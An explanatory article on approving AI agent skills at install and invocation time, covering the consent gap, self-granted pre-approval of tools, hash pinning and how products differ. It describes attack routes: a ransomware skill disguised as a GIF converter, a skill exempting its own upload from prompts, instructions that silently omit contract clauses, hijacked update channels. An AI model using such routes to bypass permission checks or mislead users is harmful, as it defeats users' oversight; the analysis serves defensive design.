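# Install-Time and Invocation-Time Approval of Agent Skills

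## How an agent skill is installed, loaded and used

An agent skill is a folder of instructions that an AI agent opens when a task requires them. The instructions are in a text file named SKILL.md, and the folder may also hold scripts the agent can run and documents it can consult. An office might keep one skill for reviewing contracts and another for filing expense claims, and its agent would open whichever fits the request. Because a skill can lead the agent to run programs and send data elsewhere, somebody has to decide what the skill may do. Depending on the product, that decision comes when a person adds the skill, when the agent opens it, or when the agent is about to act on it.

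A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent inside a harness, a program that gives it tools and carries out its requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its coding assistant Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness provides access to files, runs commands, checks permissions and keeps the loop of requests and results going. When the model needs a file, it writes a request in a set form, and the harness reads the file and adds the contents to the conversation. That is one tool call, or action, and a task may take dozens. A session is one continuous conversation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time.

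Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The company wanted people to adapt one general agent to many jobs instead of building a separate agent for each. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new colleague. On 18 December 2025 Anthropic released the format as an open standard. The standard's website, Agent Skills, now lists 37 products that support it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A July 2026 crawl for *@skills* (2026) found 56,804 skill folders in 1,133 public repositories, though this figure probably includes many copies because some repositories re-host other people's collections. The crawl also found 138 skills published by Amazon Web Services and 92 by Google.

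### Inside the folder

A hypothetical skill, `meeting-report`, turns meeting notes into a report and publishes it on a team's internal site. Its folder has three files.

```
meeting-report/
├── SKILL.md
├── references/
│   └── house-style.md
└── scripts/
    └── extract_items.py
```

The SKILL.md file might look like this:

```markdown
---
name: meeting-report
description: Turns meeting notes into a formatted report and
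  publishes it on the team site. Use when the user asks for
  a report or minutes from notes.
---

# Meeting report

1. Read the notes file that the user names.
2. Read references/house-style.md for headings and tone.
3. Run scripts/extract_items.py on the notes to list
   decisions and tasks.
4. Write the report to the reports folder.
5. Upload it with the `teamsite publish` command, which
   uses the login saved on this machine.
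```

The block between the dashed lines is the frontmatter, a short header that software can parse. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two fields, a name and a description. The name may have up to 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description may have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Authors can also add a licence, a note on the software the skill needs, or a list of pre-approved tools in the experimental `allowed-tools` field. Everything below the header is the body, where the author can write anything in any form. Li and colleagues point out that no mechanism checks that the body keeps to the purpose in the description.

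### Installing

Installing a skill essentially means copying this folder to a place where a harness looks for skills. The command in GitLab's *glab skills install* writes SKILL.md files into `.agents/skills/`, either inside the current project or in the user's home directory. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and other agents can share this directory. In Claude Code, a person can also create the folder by hand under `~/.claude/skills/`. On claude.ai, Anthropic's web product, users upload a zip file. Install locations vary more than the format does, and *@skills* counted 54 different install directories across agents.

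Skills can be added or changed on a user's machine without a separate install step. Chromium's *Agent Skills*, the guide for developers of Google's open-source browser, recommends installing a skill as a symbolic link rather than a copy, so that the skill changes whenever the developer updates the source code. Claude Code downloads the skills that a user has enabled on claude.ai and checks for changes about every ten minutes during an active session. Skills can also be stored in a software project, and anyone who copies the project to their machine gets them without running an install command. Agent Skills' *Adding skills support*, a guide for people who build harnesses, suggests loading such skills only after the user has marked the project folder as trusted.

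### Loading on demand

The harness shows the model only as much of an installed skill as it needs at the time. Anthropic calls this design progressive disclosure, and it is also known as on-demand loading. It has three stages.

At startup the harness scans its skill directories and puts each skill's name and description into the model's context. This takes up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). For `meeting-report`, the context now includes the skill's name and when to use it, but not its five steps. If the list of skills exceeds its size limit, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least.

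**Instructions.** When a user asks for minutes of Tuesday's meeting, the model compares the request with the skill descriptions and decides that `meeting-report` applies. Li and colleagues write this decision as a function r(q, m), where q is the request and m is a skill's name and description. The function returns 1 if the skill is relevant and 0 if not. Most harnesses have no keyword rule for this decision and leave it to the model's judgement, which relies on a description written by the skill's author. If r is 1, the body of SKILL.md enters the context, and each such loading is called an invocation. A person can also invoke a skill directly, in Claude Code by typing a slash and the skill's name.

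A harness can let the model load a skill's instructions in two ways. The simpler way is to have the model open SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool. The harness can also provide a special tool for loading skills, such as Gemini CLI's `activate_skill`. According to the Agent Skills guide, one advantage of a special tool is that the harness can enforce permissions or ask for the user's consent when the model calls it. An ordinary file read gives the harness no obvious point at which to do this, because loading a skill looks like any other read.

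The body of a skill may point to further files, which the agent opens only when it needs them. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* gives the example of a PDF skill that includes a guide to filling in forms. An agent asked only to summarise a PDF never reads that guide. The agent runs scripts as commands, and normally only their output enters the context, not their source code. When `extract_items.py` prints a list of decisions and tasks, the model sees the list but not how the script made it or anything else the script did. The agent can read the script first, and a careful user could ask it to, but the format gives it no reason to do so. Part of the appeal of running a script without reading it is that even a long program's code takes up no context.

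*Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a study of software-engineering skills from four online marketplaces, found that the average SKILL.md was 2,078 tokens long. At that length, twenty skills would take up about 41,600 tokens if the harness loaded them in full, but roughly 2,000 if it loaded only their names and descriptions. A few skills are far longer; the longest in the study had 37,499 tokens.

Once loaded, a skill's instructions tend to stay in the model's context. In Claude Code, they enter the conversation as a single message and remain there for later turns. In Gemini CLI, a skill stays active until the session ends. The model therefore still has the instructions for publishing reports when it handles the user's next request, even if that request has nothing to do with meetings.

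### What a loaded skill can reach

The last step of `meeting-report` succeeds, even though the skill's folder contains no password, because the user's machine already holds a login for the team site and the agent's session runs with the user's own access. In general, a skill works with whatever the session can already reach. In Claude Code, the agent can use any command that the user could type at the terminal, subject to the permission settings.

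What the same folder can do depends on where it runs. Anthropic runs skills on its developer API in a sealed container without network access, so `meeting-report` could write its report there but couldn't upload it. On claude.ai, network access depends on user and administrator settings. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer, unless the user turns on an isolation mode that restricts it. A reader can't tell from SKILL.md which of these situations will apply.

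Anthropic advises users to treat adding a skill like installing software. The stakes are similar, but a skill behaves less like software because much of it is prose that a model interprets, and what the agent does with it depends on the request, the model and the rest of the conversation.

### Three points of decision

A harness can stop and ask a person at three points between when the folder is copied and when a report appears on the team site. At installation, the person decides whether the skill may be present and available to the agent (install approval). At invocation, the person decides whether the agent may load the skill for the task at hand (invocation approval). Before an action such as the upload, the person decides whether that one tool call may go ahead (step confirmation).

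"Invocation-time approval" covers both invocation approval and step confirmation, since both happen while the agent is working. They need separate names because the user sees different information at each. A user approving the loading of `meeting-report` typically sees a name and a description, while a user confirming the upload can see the actual command and the file name.

Gemini CLI separates the first two decisions clearly. As Google's *Managing Agent Skills* sets out, it asks the user to confirm the source when installing from a remote address, and asks again every time the agent wants to activate a skill. The second prompt, described in Google's *Agent Skills*, gives the skill's name, its purpose and the directory that the agent will be able to read. (Gemini CLI stopped serving Google's consumer accounts on 18 June 2026. Its successor, Antigravity CLI, keeps support for skills, according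 to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).)

Claude Code offers step confirmation in its manual mode, where it asks before editing files or running shell commands. Recent versions now start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode instead of manual mode. In auto mode, a model that classifies actions by risk reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones rather than asking the user.

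The skill format allows such differences because it doesn't specify when an agent must ask the user for approval. Agent Plugins, a newer standard for bundling skills with other extensions, doesn't specify this either. Representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed the standard, and Kirschner (2026) explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that it deliberately leaves installation, permissions and approval flows to each product. A skill's author can therefore write one folder for dozens of agents without knowing what any of their users will have to approve.

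Suppose a user's agent invokes `meeting-report` 200 times a year over 100 sessions, or twice in an average session. Each invocation takes five actions, one per numbered step: two file reads, one script run, one file write, and one upload with the stored credential. (Loading SKILL.md counts as the invocation, not as a sixth action, even if the model does it with an ordinary file read.) One installation therefore leads to 200 invocations and 1,000 actions a year.

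Those actions carry unequal risks. If the agent writes a bad report with Claude Code's editing tool, the user can restore the earlier version of the file, because the harness takes a snapshot before each edit. Snapshots don't cover remote systems, so they can't undo an upload, and colleagues may have read the page by the time anyone notices the problem. The risk of running the script is harder to judge, because the command line shows the name `extract_items.py` and the notes file, but a person has to open the script to see what it does.

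## What approving an installation covers

A person who installs `meeting-report` has usually seen its name and a two- or three-line description. Some also open SKILL.md, and a few read the script. They approve what they read that day, but from then on the model may load the skill in any session.

By approving an installation, the user therefore makes the skill available for ongoing use. The approval starts no task and sends no data. In the running example, the user gives one approval in January, before any of the 200 requests, 200 invocations, or 1,000 actions.

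An installed skill stays available until someone removes it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, deleting a skill's folder removes it from the current session's list, but instructions already loaded stay in the conversation. A marketplace that withdraws a skill can't remove the copies on users' machines. Li and colleagues cite a case in which hosting platforms removed a harmful skill within twelve hours of a warning, but installed copies remained. Users also forget what they have installed, and Claude Code's `/skill-doctor` command flags skills nobody has ever invoked.

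### The consent gap

Li and colleagues use two sets of actions to describe the mismatch between what a person approves and what can follow. The set A contains everything the agent can do, including file operations, network calls, and starting other programs. The set D is the subset of A declared in the skill's description or in the optional fields of its header. A person who has read only the description has approved with D in mind, but nothing in the format confines the agent to D once it loads the skill, and the skill's instructions can direct it to do anything in A. The consent gap is A \ D, the set of actions that the agent can take but the skill doesn't declare.

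For `meeting-report` in Claude Code, D covers reading the notes, writing a report and publishing it. A covers any command the user could type, including one that emails the notes to a stranger. The gap between D and A includes that command, and also running `extract_items.py`, which the description doesn't mention. A few lines of prose don't specify an exact set of actions, and honest skills routinely do things their descriptions leave out, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to whether a skill is harmful. It better reflects how much the user took on trust, which reading the skill's files reduces. Someone who has read step 3 knows about the script, and someone who has read the script knows roughly what it does.

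Three features of the grant make the gap matter more. The approval persists across sessions. It also doesn't distinguish between actions, so it covers both reading a style guide and publishing a page to the whole team, even though the user can't undo the publishing. Finally, it applies to the skill rather than to a particular version of its files, so the approval a user gave in January still holds after the author rewrites the instructions in June.

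In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL, a security research group, demonstrated a skill that they presented as a GIF converter but that ran ransomware. Li and colleagues point out that a user approving an image converter had no reason to expect the approval to also cover persistent file changes, outgoing connections and program downloads.

A skill's effects can also outlast the skill. Many agents read standing instructions at startup from files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. If a skill leads the agent to edit one of those files, the edit changes how the agent behaves in later sessions, including those that never load the skill, and deleting the skill's folder doesn't reverse it.

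Extensions for language models don't have to work this way. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, let a model call outside services only through each plugin's fixed list of operations, and users switched plugins on for one conversation at a time. According to Li and colleagues, the scheme ended due to low adoption, partly because writing a plugin took programming skill and the fixed list couldn't express long procedures. Agent skills removed both obstacles by letting authors write free prose, which also makes D hard to determine.

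### One approval and many uses

Li and colleagues list among the framework's trust assumptions that one installation approval authorises every later activation. The argument that this leaves people approving things they cannot foresee can be set out in four premises:

1. After installation, the model chooses when to load the skill.
2. The person doesn't know, when installing, which tasks the skill will serve.
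3. The same instructions lead to different actions in different tasks.
4. Loading the skill and acting on it require no new decision from the person.

Thus one approval authorises many uses that the person has not seen and could not have described.

The argument assumes that the model chooses when to use a skill, which is true by default but easy to change. In Claude Code, an author can add `disable-model-invocation: true` to the skill's header so that only the user can start it. Anthropic recommends this for skills with side effects, such as deploying software or sending messages. Users can do the same in their own settings without editing the skill's files, except for skills installed through a plugin, which they manage separately. If `meeting-report` ran only when somebody typed its name, a person would start each of the 200 uses with a particular meeting in mind, and the argument would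 lose most of its force. But few users will change the setting for every skill, and having to type a skill's name removes much of the convenience of on-demand loading.

How much a user knows about future tasks when approving an installation depends on the skill. A description limited to meeting notes narrows the range of tasks considerably, while one offering help with "documents" barely narrows it. A user who installs a skill for a single job and deletes it that afternoon knows the task exactly. With most installations, though, the approval stays in force as the user's work changes, and the model, not the user, determines whether a new request fits the description.

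The strongest of the four claims is that fixed instructions have varying effects. Suppose that in March the user asks for minutes of a planning meeting, and in June for minutes of a meeting about which colleagues will lose their jobs. The skill hasn't changed, its author meant no harm, and the user may have read every line before installing it. But if the agent follows the same steps in June, it puts the names of those colleagues on the team site. A careful model might stop and ask, but the instructions direct it to publish. Li and colleagues make the general point that inspecting a skill's contents doesn't reveal all the behaviour it will produce across the requests users might make. The variation matters less for a skill that holds only reference material, such as a guide to house style, because it gives the agent no step to carry out.

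The harness determines whether later decisions are required. The argument applies in full only where a product requires no approval before loading a skill or acting on it.

The four premises don't count against ordinary software such as a spreadsheet program. People install it once and use it for years on files that didn't exist at the time, but they open the program, choose the file and press the button that sends it, so the later uses involve decisions of their own. A skill is closer to a program that runs in the background and acts on whatever it finds, and people have good reason to think harder before installing that kind of program.

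### Why installation is not a blanket permission

The main objection to the consent-gap analysis begins with the fact that installing `meeting-report` adds nothing to the set A. The agent could already read the notes, run a Python script and call `teamsite publish`, because the user's account can do all three. Installation by itself also doesn't remove any prompts. Anthropic states that the user's permission settings still govern every tool that a skill hasn't listed for pre-approval. In manual mode, the person who approved the skill in January still sees the upload command in June, including the file name, and can refuse it.

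On this view, Li and colleagues overstate their case when they write that installation grants all of A without confirmation of individual actions. The format neither requires nor rules out confirmation. They acknowledge elsewhere that a runtime can restrict A itself, for example by cutting off the network.

The objection is right about system permissions, so the approval should be described as giving a new author influence over choices the agent was already free to make. Before January, the agent would have published a page only if the user asked. Afterwards, it will try to publish one whenever somebody asks for minutes. How much the author can get the agent to do without a further decision depends on which actions require a prompt first, and three kinds of case require none.

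A mode such as Claude Code's auto mode prompts the user to approve few actions. A classifier may still block an upload, but the user doesn't get to decide.

Another is pre-approval, which the skill's author can write into the skill. With one more line in its header, `meeting-report` could ship with its own exemption:

```yaml
allowed-tools: Bash(teamsite publish *)
```

Claude Code would then run the upload without asking during the turn that invokes the skill, unless the user or an administrator had set a rule to ask about or deny that command. The `allowed-tools` field also affects commands that an author embeds in SKILL.md for Claude Code to run before the model reads the text. Claude Code never prompts for these commands. Outside auto mode, it cancels the loading if the permission rules don't allow one of them, but the author can prevent this by listing the command under `allowed-tools`.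 A user who installs such a skill without reading the header may not know that they have agreed to fewer permission prompts later.

The third kind involves no action. For example, a skill for reviewing contracts might tell the agent to treat automatic renewal as a standard term and leave it out of the summary. The agent reads the contract as asked and writes a summary that omits the clause. It runs no suspicious command, so no step confirmation could catch the omission. The user could catch it only by reading the skill's instructions or checking the contract independently.

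Installing a skill can fairly be called "blanket approval" when prompts are off or the skill has pre-approved its own risky steps. In manual mode with no pre-approval, the term fits uploads and shell commands poorly, but it still fits the way the skill shapes the agent's answers.

### The case for reviewing at installation

Approval at installation is worth the effort because no task is waiting on the decision, as one is when a prompt appears later. The person can open the folder, run a scanner, look up the author and ask a colleague, and can put the decision off until tomorrow.

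Reading a skill's SKILL.md before installing it is often feasible. A file of the average length in *Inside the Skill Market* takes six or seven minutes to read, or about two seconds per use for a skill used 200 times a year. The longest file in the study would take around two hours. Neither figure includes scripts, which take longer to read per line and which many users of an office skill couldn't judge.

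When users lack the expertise to review a skill, an organisation can have somebody else review it. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends that teams keep their skills in a shared repository and handle each change as a pull request, which is a proposed edit that colleagues review before it takes effect. Named owners would approve the changes using a short security checklist. Programmers already handle code this way. Each change needs only one review for everybody who uses the skill, and the review leaves a record of who approved what, which clicking an install button generally doesn't.

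Install review suits questions with stable answers, such as who wrote the skill, what its scripts contain and whether it pre-approves any tools. A review at install in January can't settle whether publishing is appropriate in June, because there's nothing to look at yet. In *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, GW OSPO, the open-source office at George Washington University, observes that people already share skills through open-source software channels, and asks whether anyone is reviewing or maintaining them.

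### Skills that are present without an install decision

All of this assumes that somebody decided to install the skill, but users often get a skill as a side effect of a different decision.

Copying a software project is the most common example. Claude Code loads skills from the directory where the user starts it and from each parent directory up to the top of the project. Skills stored further down load when the agent first reads or edits a file in their part of the project, and they stay available for the rest of the session. A project's skill can also replace one that comes with Claude Code. For example, if the project contains a skill named `code-review`, typing `/code-review` runs the project's version.

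Claude Code's folder trust dialog covers less than it might seem to. A project's skill folder that doubles as a plugin, with its own background commands and servers, loads as a plugin only after the user accepts the dialog. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code applies the pre-approvals in an ordinary project skill's `allowed-tools` field even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted, and advises people to check that field before running Claude Code there. The advice is sound, but it asks users to do an install review for a skill they never installed. One could argue that they chose to trust the project when they copied it, since they will probably run its code.

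Account syncing means that a user who enables a skill on claude.ai, perhaps for a chat in the browser, will also find it in Claude Code on any machine where they sign in with that account. The agent may have access to their files and saved logins on that machine. The account can also include skills that an employer has provided, and a few of Anthropic's own, such as those for PDF files and spreadsheets, always sync. Users can turn syncing off for a machine.

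In a terminal session on the user's own machine, Claude Code won't run commands embedded in a synced skill, and it strips the skill's description of characters that could imitate the program's internal formatting. Anthropic says it has separate rules for synced skills because they come from the user's account and aren't files the user wrote on that machine. The user didn't write the skills in a project copied from a stranger either, but Claude Code can still run their embedded commands, subject to the usual permission rules.

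Skills also arrive with software libraries. Programmers build on packages of other people's code, called dependencies, and some packages now include skills that teach an agent how to use them. Dart's *Skills CLI 1.0* provides a tool for this in Google's Dart language, and *Delivering Skills in NuGet packages* (Lander, 2026) describes the equivalent for Microsoft's .NET. A programmer who adds a library to read spreadsheets may not think of it as a source of instructions for their agent. pnpm's *Agent Skills* describes how a JavaScript package manager, a program that downloads dependencies, can separate installing a package from approving its skills. pnpm looks for skills only in the packages a project names directly, not in the packages those rely on, and makes none of them available to the agent until somebody approves the package. The installation finishes either way, so a programmer can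 use the library while its skills await approval.

Finally, the agent can produce skills itself. Claude Code's `/verify` command builds and runs the user's program to check a change. If there is no recorded procedure for doing so, the agent works one out and saves it as a skill in the project. A skill saved at the top of the project replaces the built-in `/verify`. In later sessions, the agent is instructed to run it before most commits (a commit saves a set of changes to the project's history), although the user asked for only one check. This is probably harmless in most cases and useful in many, since it avoids rediscovering the same steps every time. Still, the user can review the skill only if they notice the new file, for instance when committing it for colleagues.

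An agent with terminal access can also run an install command such as GitLab's, whether the user suggested the skill or the agent found it. The harness's prompt for that shell command then serves as the install approval, and the user sees a line of text containing the skill's name. In a mode that doesn't prompt for shell commands, the user may never see that line.

### When a skill changes after approval

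An approval has to attach to something, and what it attaches to determines which changes reach the user without a new decision.

| Approval attaches to | What can change without a new decision | What triggers a new decision |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A name | The files, the version and sometimes the owner | A different name |
| A publisher or source | Anything that publisher releases | A different publisher or source |
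| A version | Nothing, provided nobody reissues a version under the same number | A new version |
| A content hash | Nothing in the folder | Any edit, including a corrected typo |

Names are a convenient but unreliable way to identify skills. In the `code-review` example, one name refers to different files in different projects. Different skills can also have names that look alike. Claude Code treats a synced skill and a local one as different skills even if their names differ only by a look-alike letter from another alphabet, and users have to tell them apart by a label in the menu.

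pnpm records its approvals mainly by package name. A programmer who approves the skills of drizzle-kit, a database tool, ends up with this entry in the project's settings:

```yaml
permissions:
  drizzle-kit:
    skills: true
```

The entry covers every skill in the package, including those in later versions. If the next release adds three skills, they become available without the user being asked again. When a package comes straight from a code repository, the approval can attach to that repository. This is closer to approving a publisher, because the approval also covers whatever the repository's maintainers add later.

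This rule has a reasonable defence. Lander presents skills in packages as a way of giving models up-to-date documentation, and a skill that stayed at last year's version would give the agent commands that no longer work. The programmer also runs the package's code and accepts updates to it, so trusting its later instructions adds less risk than trusting a stranger's. But the programmer approved only the skills that existed that day. A package that had one skill about database changes could later ship another about publishing, and the January entry would cover both.

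In Claude Code, a change to a skill can take effect within minutes. The program watches its skill folders and picks up an edited SKILL.md in the current session. Edits to synced skills arrive when it next checks claude.ai, which can take about forty minutes if the session is idle. Text the agent loaded before the edit does not change, but the next invocation loads the new version. Authors need this when improving their own skills. It also lets an organisation correct a faulty skill across all its machines within hours, but it means that a skill that writes meeting minutes may follow different instructions in the afternoon than it did in the morning.

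Attackers can also cause harm through updates, because anyone who takes control of a trusted skill's distribution channel inherits the approvals its users have already given.

#### Pinning to a hash

A content hash closes much of this gap. A hash function turns a file or folder into a short string of fixed length, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different string. The tool stores the hash of the files as they were at approval. When it later encounters a folder with the same name, it computes that folder's hash and accepts the folder only if the two hashes match. The stored hashes usually go in a lockfile, a small text file that the team keeps with the project.

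Several tools now do this for skills. Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, has a skill installer called dotagents whose lockfile pins each skill to an exact commit and SHA-256 hash. Astro's *lockfile*, part of the documentation for the installer rosie, shows each skill's source, its commit and a mark of `pin` or `auto`, with a dash in place of the commit for skills installed from a local folder. Gooding (2026), in *vlt 1.5.0 Adds Agent Skills Management*, reports that vlt, another JavaScript package manager, links skills from dependencies and records their versions in a lockfile. vlt also uses data from the security company Socket to filter out packages known to be malicious.

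A lockfile entry proves that a skill's files haven't changed since the entry was written, but not that anybody read them. ski, a very small open-source project, tries to tie the lockfile to a review. Its `add` command has the user review skills before it writes the lockfile, its `install` command checks each skill against the lockfile so that teammates get the approved files, and its `update` command lets the user review what has changed. A check at installation can't detect later edits to the installed copy. Detecting those requires comparing the files again, ideally each time the agent loads the skill.

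#### What a hash leaves out

Suppose the author of `meeting-report` replaces `references/house-style.md` with an instruction to fetch the current house style from a web page. What the agent does then depends on both F and the page's contents at that moment. H(F) covers the instruction, including the page's address, but not the contents, which can change every day. The same applies to a script that downloads the newest release of a library each time it runs. A reviewer at installation may find nothing wrong with the instruction or the script, because the text or code they will later fetch doesn't exist yet.

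A survey that Li and colleagues cite examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, refer to outside sources of instructions that it classed as untrusted. Those skills accounted for 6.7 million installations.

An author can avoid the problem by putting the material inside the folder and naming exact versions of any libraries. A user can limit it by running the skill without network access, if the task allows. Both options stop the skill from fetching the current house style, which the author wanted it to use. Shipping skills inside packages partly solves this, because the documentation is updated with the package. A lockfile can record the update, and the agent doesn't have to fetch the new text in the middle of a task.

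#### The cost of asking again

If hashes can detect every change inside the folder, a harness could require a new approval each time. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes something close to that at Workloft, a small firm. The firm pinned 60 skills, plugins and local tool packages on the machine that runs its agents. A scan at four each morning compares the files with the record, takes about six seconds and sends an alert listing anything new, altered or missing. It gave the right answer in all ten cases that its designers planted as a test. The firm's existing configuration scan had missed most of the tampering, including a single line added to a skill's instructions. Ten planted cases are weak evidence of how the scan would handle real attacks, but hashes are good at detecting any change. Because the scan runs once a day, an altered skill could be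 in use for most of a day before the alert goes out.

This takes almost no computing, and most of the work is in the reviews. If each of the 60 items changed once a month, someone at the firm would have to review two changes a day, most of them reworded sentences or bug fixes. Showing only the changed lines makes each review shorter. Asking only about changes to scripts would mean fewer reviews, but it would let through the added line of instructions, and the prose in a skill can do as much damage as the code. A person who approves two harmless changes every day also has less reason to read the next one closely.

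Workloft also won't record a changed item as trusted until the change is 14 days old, unless someone overrides the rule and writes down why. The delay gives other people time to discover a bad update first, but it holds back good updates, including security fixes, for just as long. If every firm waited 14 days, fewer people would be running the new version and finding its faults.

Sharing the work probably saves more than any of these. Twenty programmers who each get the two daily prompts would together make 40 decisions a day. With the kind of pull-request review Trent recommends, one owner makes two decisions a day, and the other nineteen programmers rely on that owner having read the changes properly.

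## Approving each use of a skill

With invocation approval, the harness prompts the user to approve `meeting-report` again in June, when the agent is about to load it for the meeting about redundancies.

Approving the use of a skill brings its instructions into the conversation, but the user still has to confirm any steps that require confirmation. Declining keeps the instructions out for this task and leaves the skill installed, but it doesn't forbid the agent from taking the steps in those instructions. An agent that can't load `meeting-report` can still write minutes in its own way, and could still run `teamsite publish` if it thought the user wanted that.

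### How Gemini CLI asks

Gemini CLI is the clearest example of invocation approval. If the user gets `meeting-report` from a remote address, the sequence that Google documents goes like this:

1. The user runs the install command, and Gemini CLI asks them to confirm the source.
2. At the start of the next session, the model receives the skill's name and description.
3. The user asks for minutes. The model judges that the description fits and calls `activate_skill`, with the skill's name as the only argument.
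4. Gemini CLI shows the user the skill's name, its purpose and the path of its folder, and waits.
5. If the user agrees, the program adds the body of SKILL.md and an outline of the folder to the conversation. It also adds the folder to the paths that the agent may read.

Read access is the only new permission the user grants here, and it often adds little. The agent may not have been able to read a skill in the user's home directory before, but a skill stored inside the project is already in the agent's working folder. Approval doesn't authorise the agent to run `extract_items.py`, but it gives the skill's author more influence, because Gemini CLI instructs the model to prioritise an active skill's guidance "within reason".

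According to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes*, version 0.39.0, released in April 2026, extended the approval prompt to skills activated in Plan Mode, where the agent works out an approach before changing anything. The highlights for later versions, up to 0.60.0 in September, mention no further change to this prompt.

Antigravity, which replaced Gemini CLI for Google's unpaid users, seems to have no equivalent. In one exercise in Google's *Authoring Google Antigravity Skills*, the user asks for a two-line Python file. The agent creates it, then loads a skill for licence headers and adds the template header to the top of the file. The user never mentioned a licence, and Google's account includes no approval between the request and the finished file. An unofficial wiki, Enola.dev, describes Antigravity's permissions as rules about actions, such as `command(git)` or `write_file(src/)`. If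 that is the whole system, a user can require a prompt before the agent writes a file, but not before it loads a skill.

### Products that leave loading to the model

OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot work much like Antigravity. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* distinguishes explicit invocation, in which the user names the skill, from implicit invocation, in which Codex picks a skill that matches the task. As of spring 2026, the document described no confirmation before implicit invocation. Copilot also decides when to use a skill, and the text of SKILL.md then goes directly into the agent's context. Microsoft's *Use Agent Skills in VS Code* describes the same automatic loading for Copilot in that editor.

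The terminal version of Copilot asks for approval later. According to GitHub, the agent can search and read files without asking, but needs approval to edit them, run destructive commands or open web addresses. One argument for this approach is that loading a skill only adds text to a conversation, and text alone changes nothing on the user's machine. But the text influences which commands the agent proposes next, and it can do damage without any command, as with the contract-review skill that leaves out a clause.

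Anthropic's Claude Code offers more control over loading, mostly through rules and settings. The model loads a skill by calling a tool named Skill, so the user's ordinary permission rules apply. An allow rule for `Skill(meeting-report)` lets the model load that skill without a prompt. A deny rule blocks it, and denying the whole Skill tool stops the model from loading any skills. If no rule applies, the user may get a prompt in manual mode. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, the classifier decides most of these prompts.

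The `disable-model-invocation` field lets only the user invoke a skill. It blocks calls from the model and removes the skill's name and description from the model's context, so the model does not normally try to call it. If the model does try, according to Anthropic, Claude Code refuses the call and tells the model not to reproduce the skill's steps another way. This instruction is necessary because blocking a skill does not block any of the commands it uses.

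The equivalent user setting, `skillOverrides`, gives each skill one of four states:

| State | What the model sees before loading | Who can start the skill |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `on` (the default) | Name and description | The user or the model |
| `name-only` | Name | The user or the model |
| `user-invocable-only` | Nothing | The user |
| `off` | Nothing | Nobody |

With an allow rule or an override, the user decides about a skill once. Only the third state lets the user decide on each use, and it needs no prompt because the skill doesn't run until the user types its name.

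### Whether typing a command is consent

If a user types `/meeting-report`, asking whether they want to load `meeting-report` looks redundant. A change to Gemini CLI by the developer NTaylorMullen (2026) removed the prompt in that case. It let users invoke skills as slash commands, with an optional request on the same line, and skipped the prompt when the program's policy would otherwise have been to ask the user. In the proposal, NTaylorMullen called the command "implicit user consent" and argued that skipping the prompt would reduce friction for experienced users. The project merged the change on 10 March 2026, although Google's release highlights don't mention it. The exemption covers only the policy's "ask" result, so a rule that denies the skill should still block it.

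The reasoning is sound with respect to the task, because someone who types a skill's name has a use for it in mind. We can't assume the same of someone who clicks yes on an unexpected prompt.

A typed command is weaker evidence of which skill the user means. In Gemini CLI, a skill in the current project overrides a personal skill with the same name. A user who types `/meeting-report` inside a colleague's project may therefore load the colleague's version when they meant their own. The activation prompt would have shown the folder's path, the only information in it that the user hadn't already supplied. A harness could keep most of the convenience by skipping the prompt only when the name refers to the same folder as last time and the folder's contents haven't changed.

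Products also differ on what counts as a command. GitHub's example puts the skill's name in the middle of an ordinary request. In Claude Code, a name at the start of a message runs the skill, while a name after other text only gives the model permission to run it. Read literally, this rule means that "don't run /deploy yet" gives permission, though a competent model would presumably wait. Anthropic advises users who only want to mention a skill to leave off the slash. Claude Code also accepts up to six names in a row at the terminal prompt, so one message can start several skills.

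Typing a skill's name is evidence that the user wants the skill, but little evidence that they know what it does. A user who never opened the skill's folder in January learns nothing about step 5 by typing the name in June.

### What a person can judge at the prompt

When the model chooses a skill and the harness asks the user to approve it, the user repeats a judgement the model has just made. Both work from the request and the skill's name and description, but the user knows more about the request. For example, the model has a file of notes from a June meeting, and the user knows that three of the people named in it haven't been told yet. The description of `meeting-report` mentions publishing on the team site, so the user has enough information to refuse, which they didn't have when they installed the skill in January.

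The prompt also lets users stop a skill that was triggered by simple mistake. In Google's exercise, somebody writing a throwaway script could have declined the licence header, and would have learned that the skill's description was too broad.

But suppose the author had ended the description at "Turns meeting notes into a formatted report." The format allows that, and the five steps would be the same. The user in June would see a harmless sentence about formatting and agree. So although the approval is meant to check the author's influence, its value depends heavily on a sentence or two that the author wrote. Showing the whole SKILL.md would remove that dependence, but few users would spend the time to read it. At six or seven minutes a reading, 200 invocations would take more than 20 hours a year.

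A prompt at this stage can't list the coming actions with any certainty, because the model writes the commands only after reading the instructions. Workato's *User confirmation* describes agents that can create tickets or update records. When confirmation is on for a skill, the user sees the skill and the exact values the agent has filled in before anything runs. Workato added this because models sometimes supply plausible but wrong values. But this confirmation comes after the agent has prepared the action, so it is closer to a step confirmation. An agent skill is free text when it loads, so there are no values to show.

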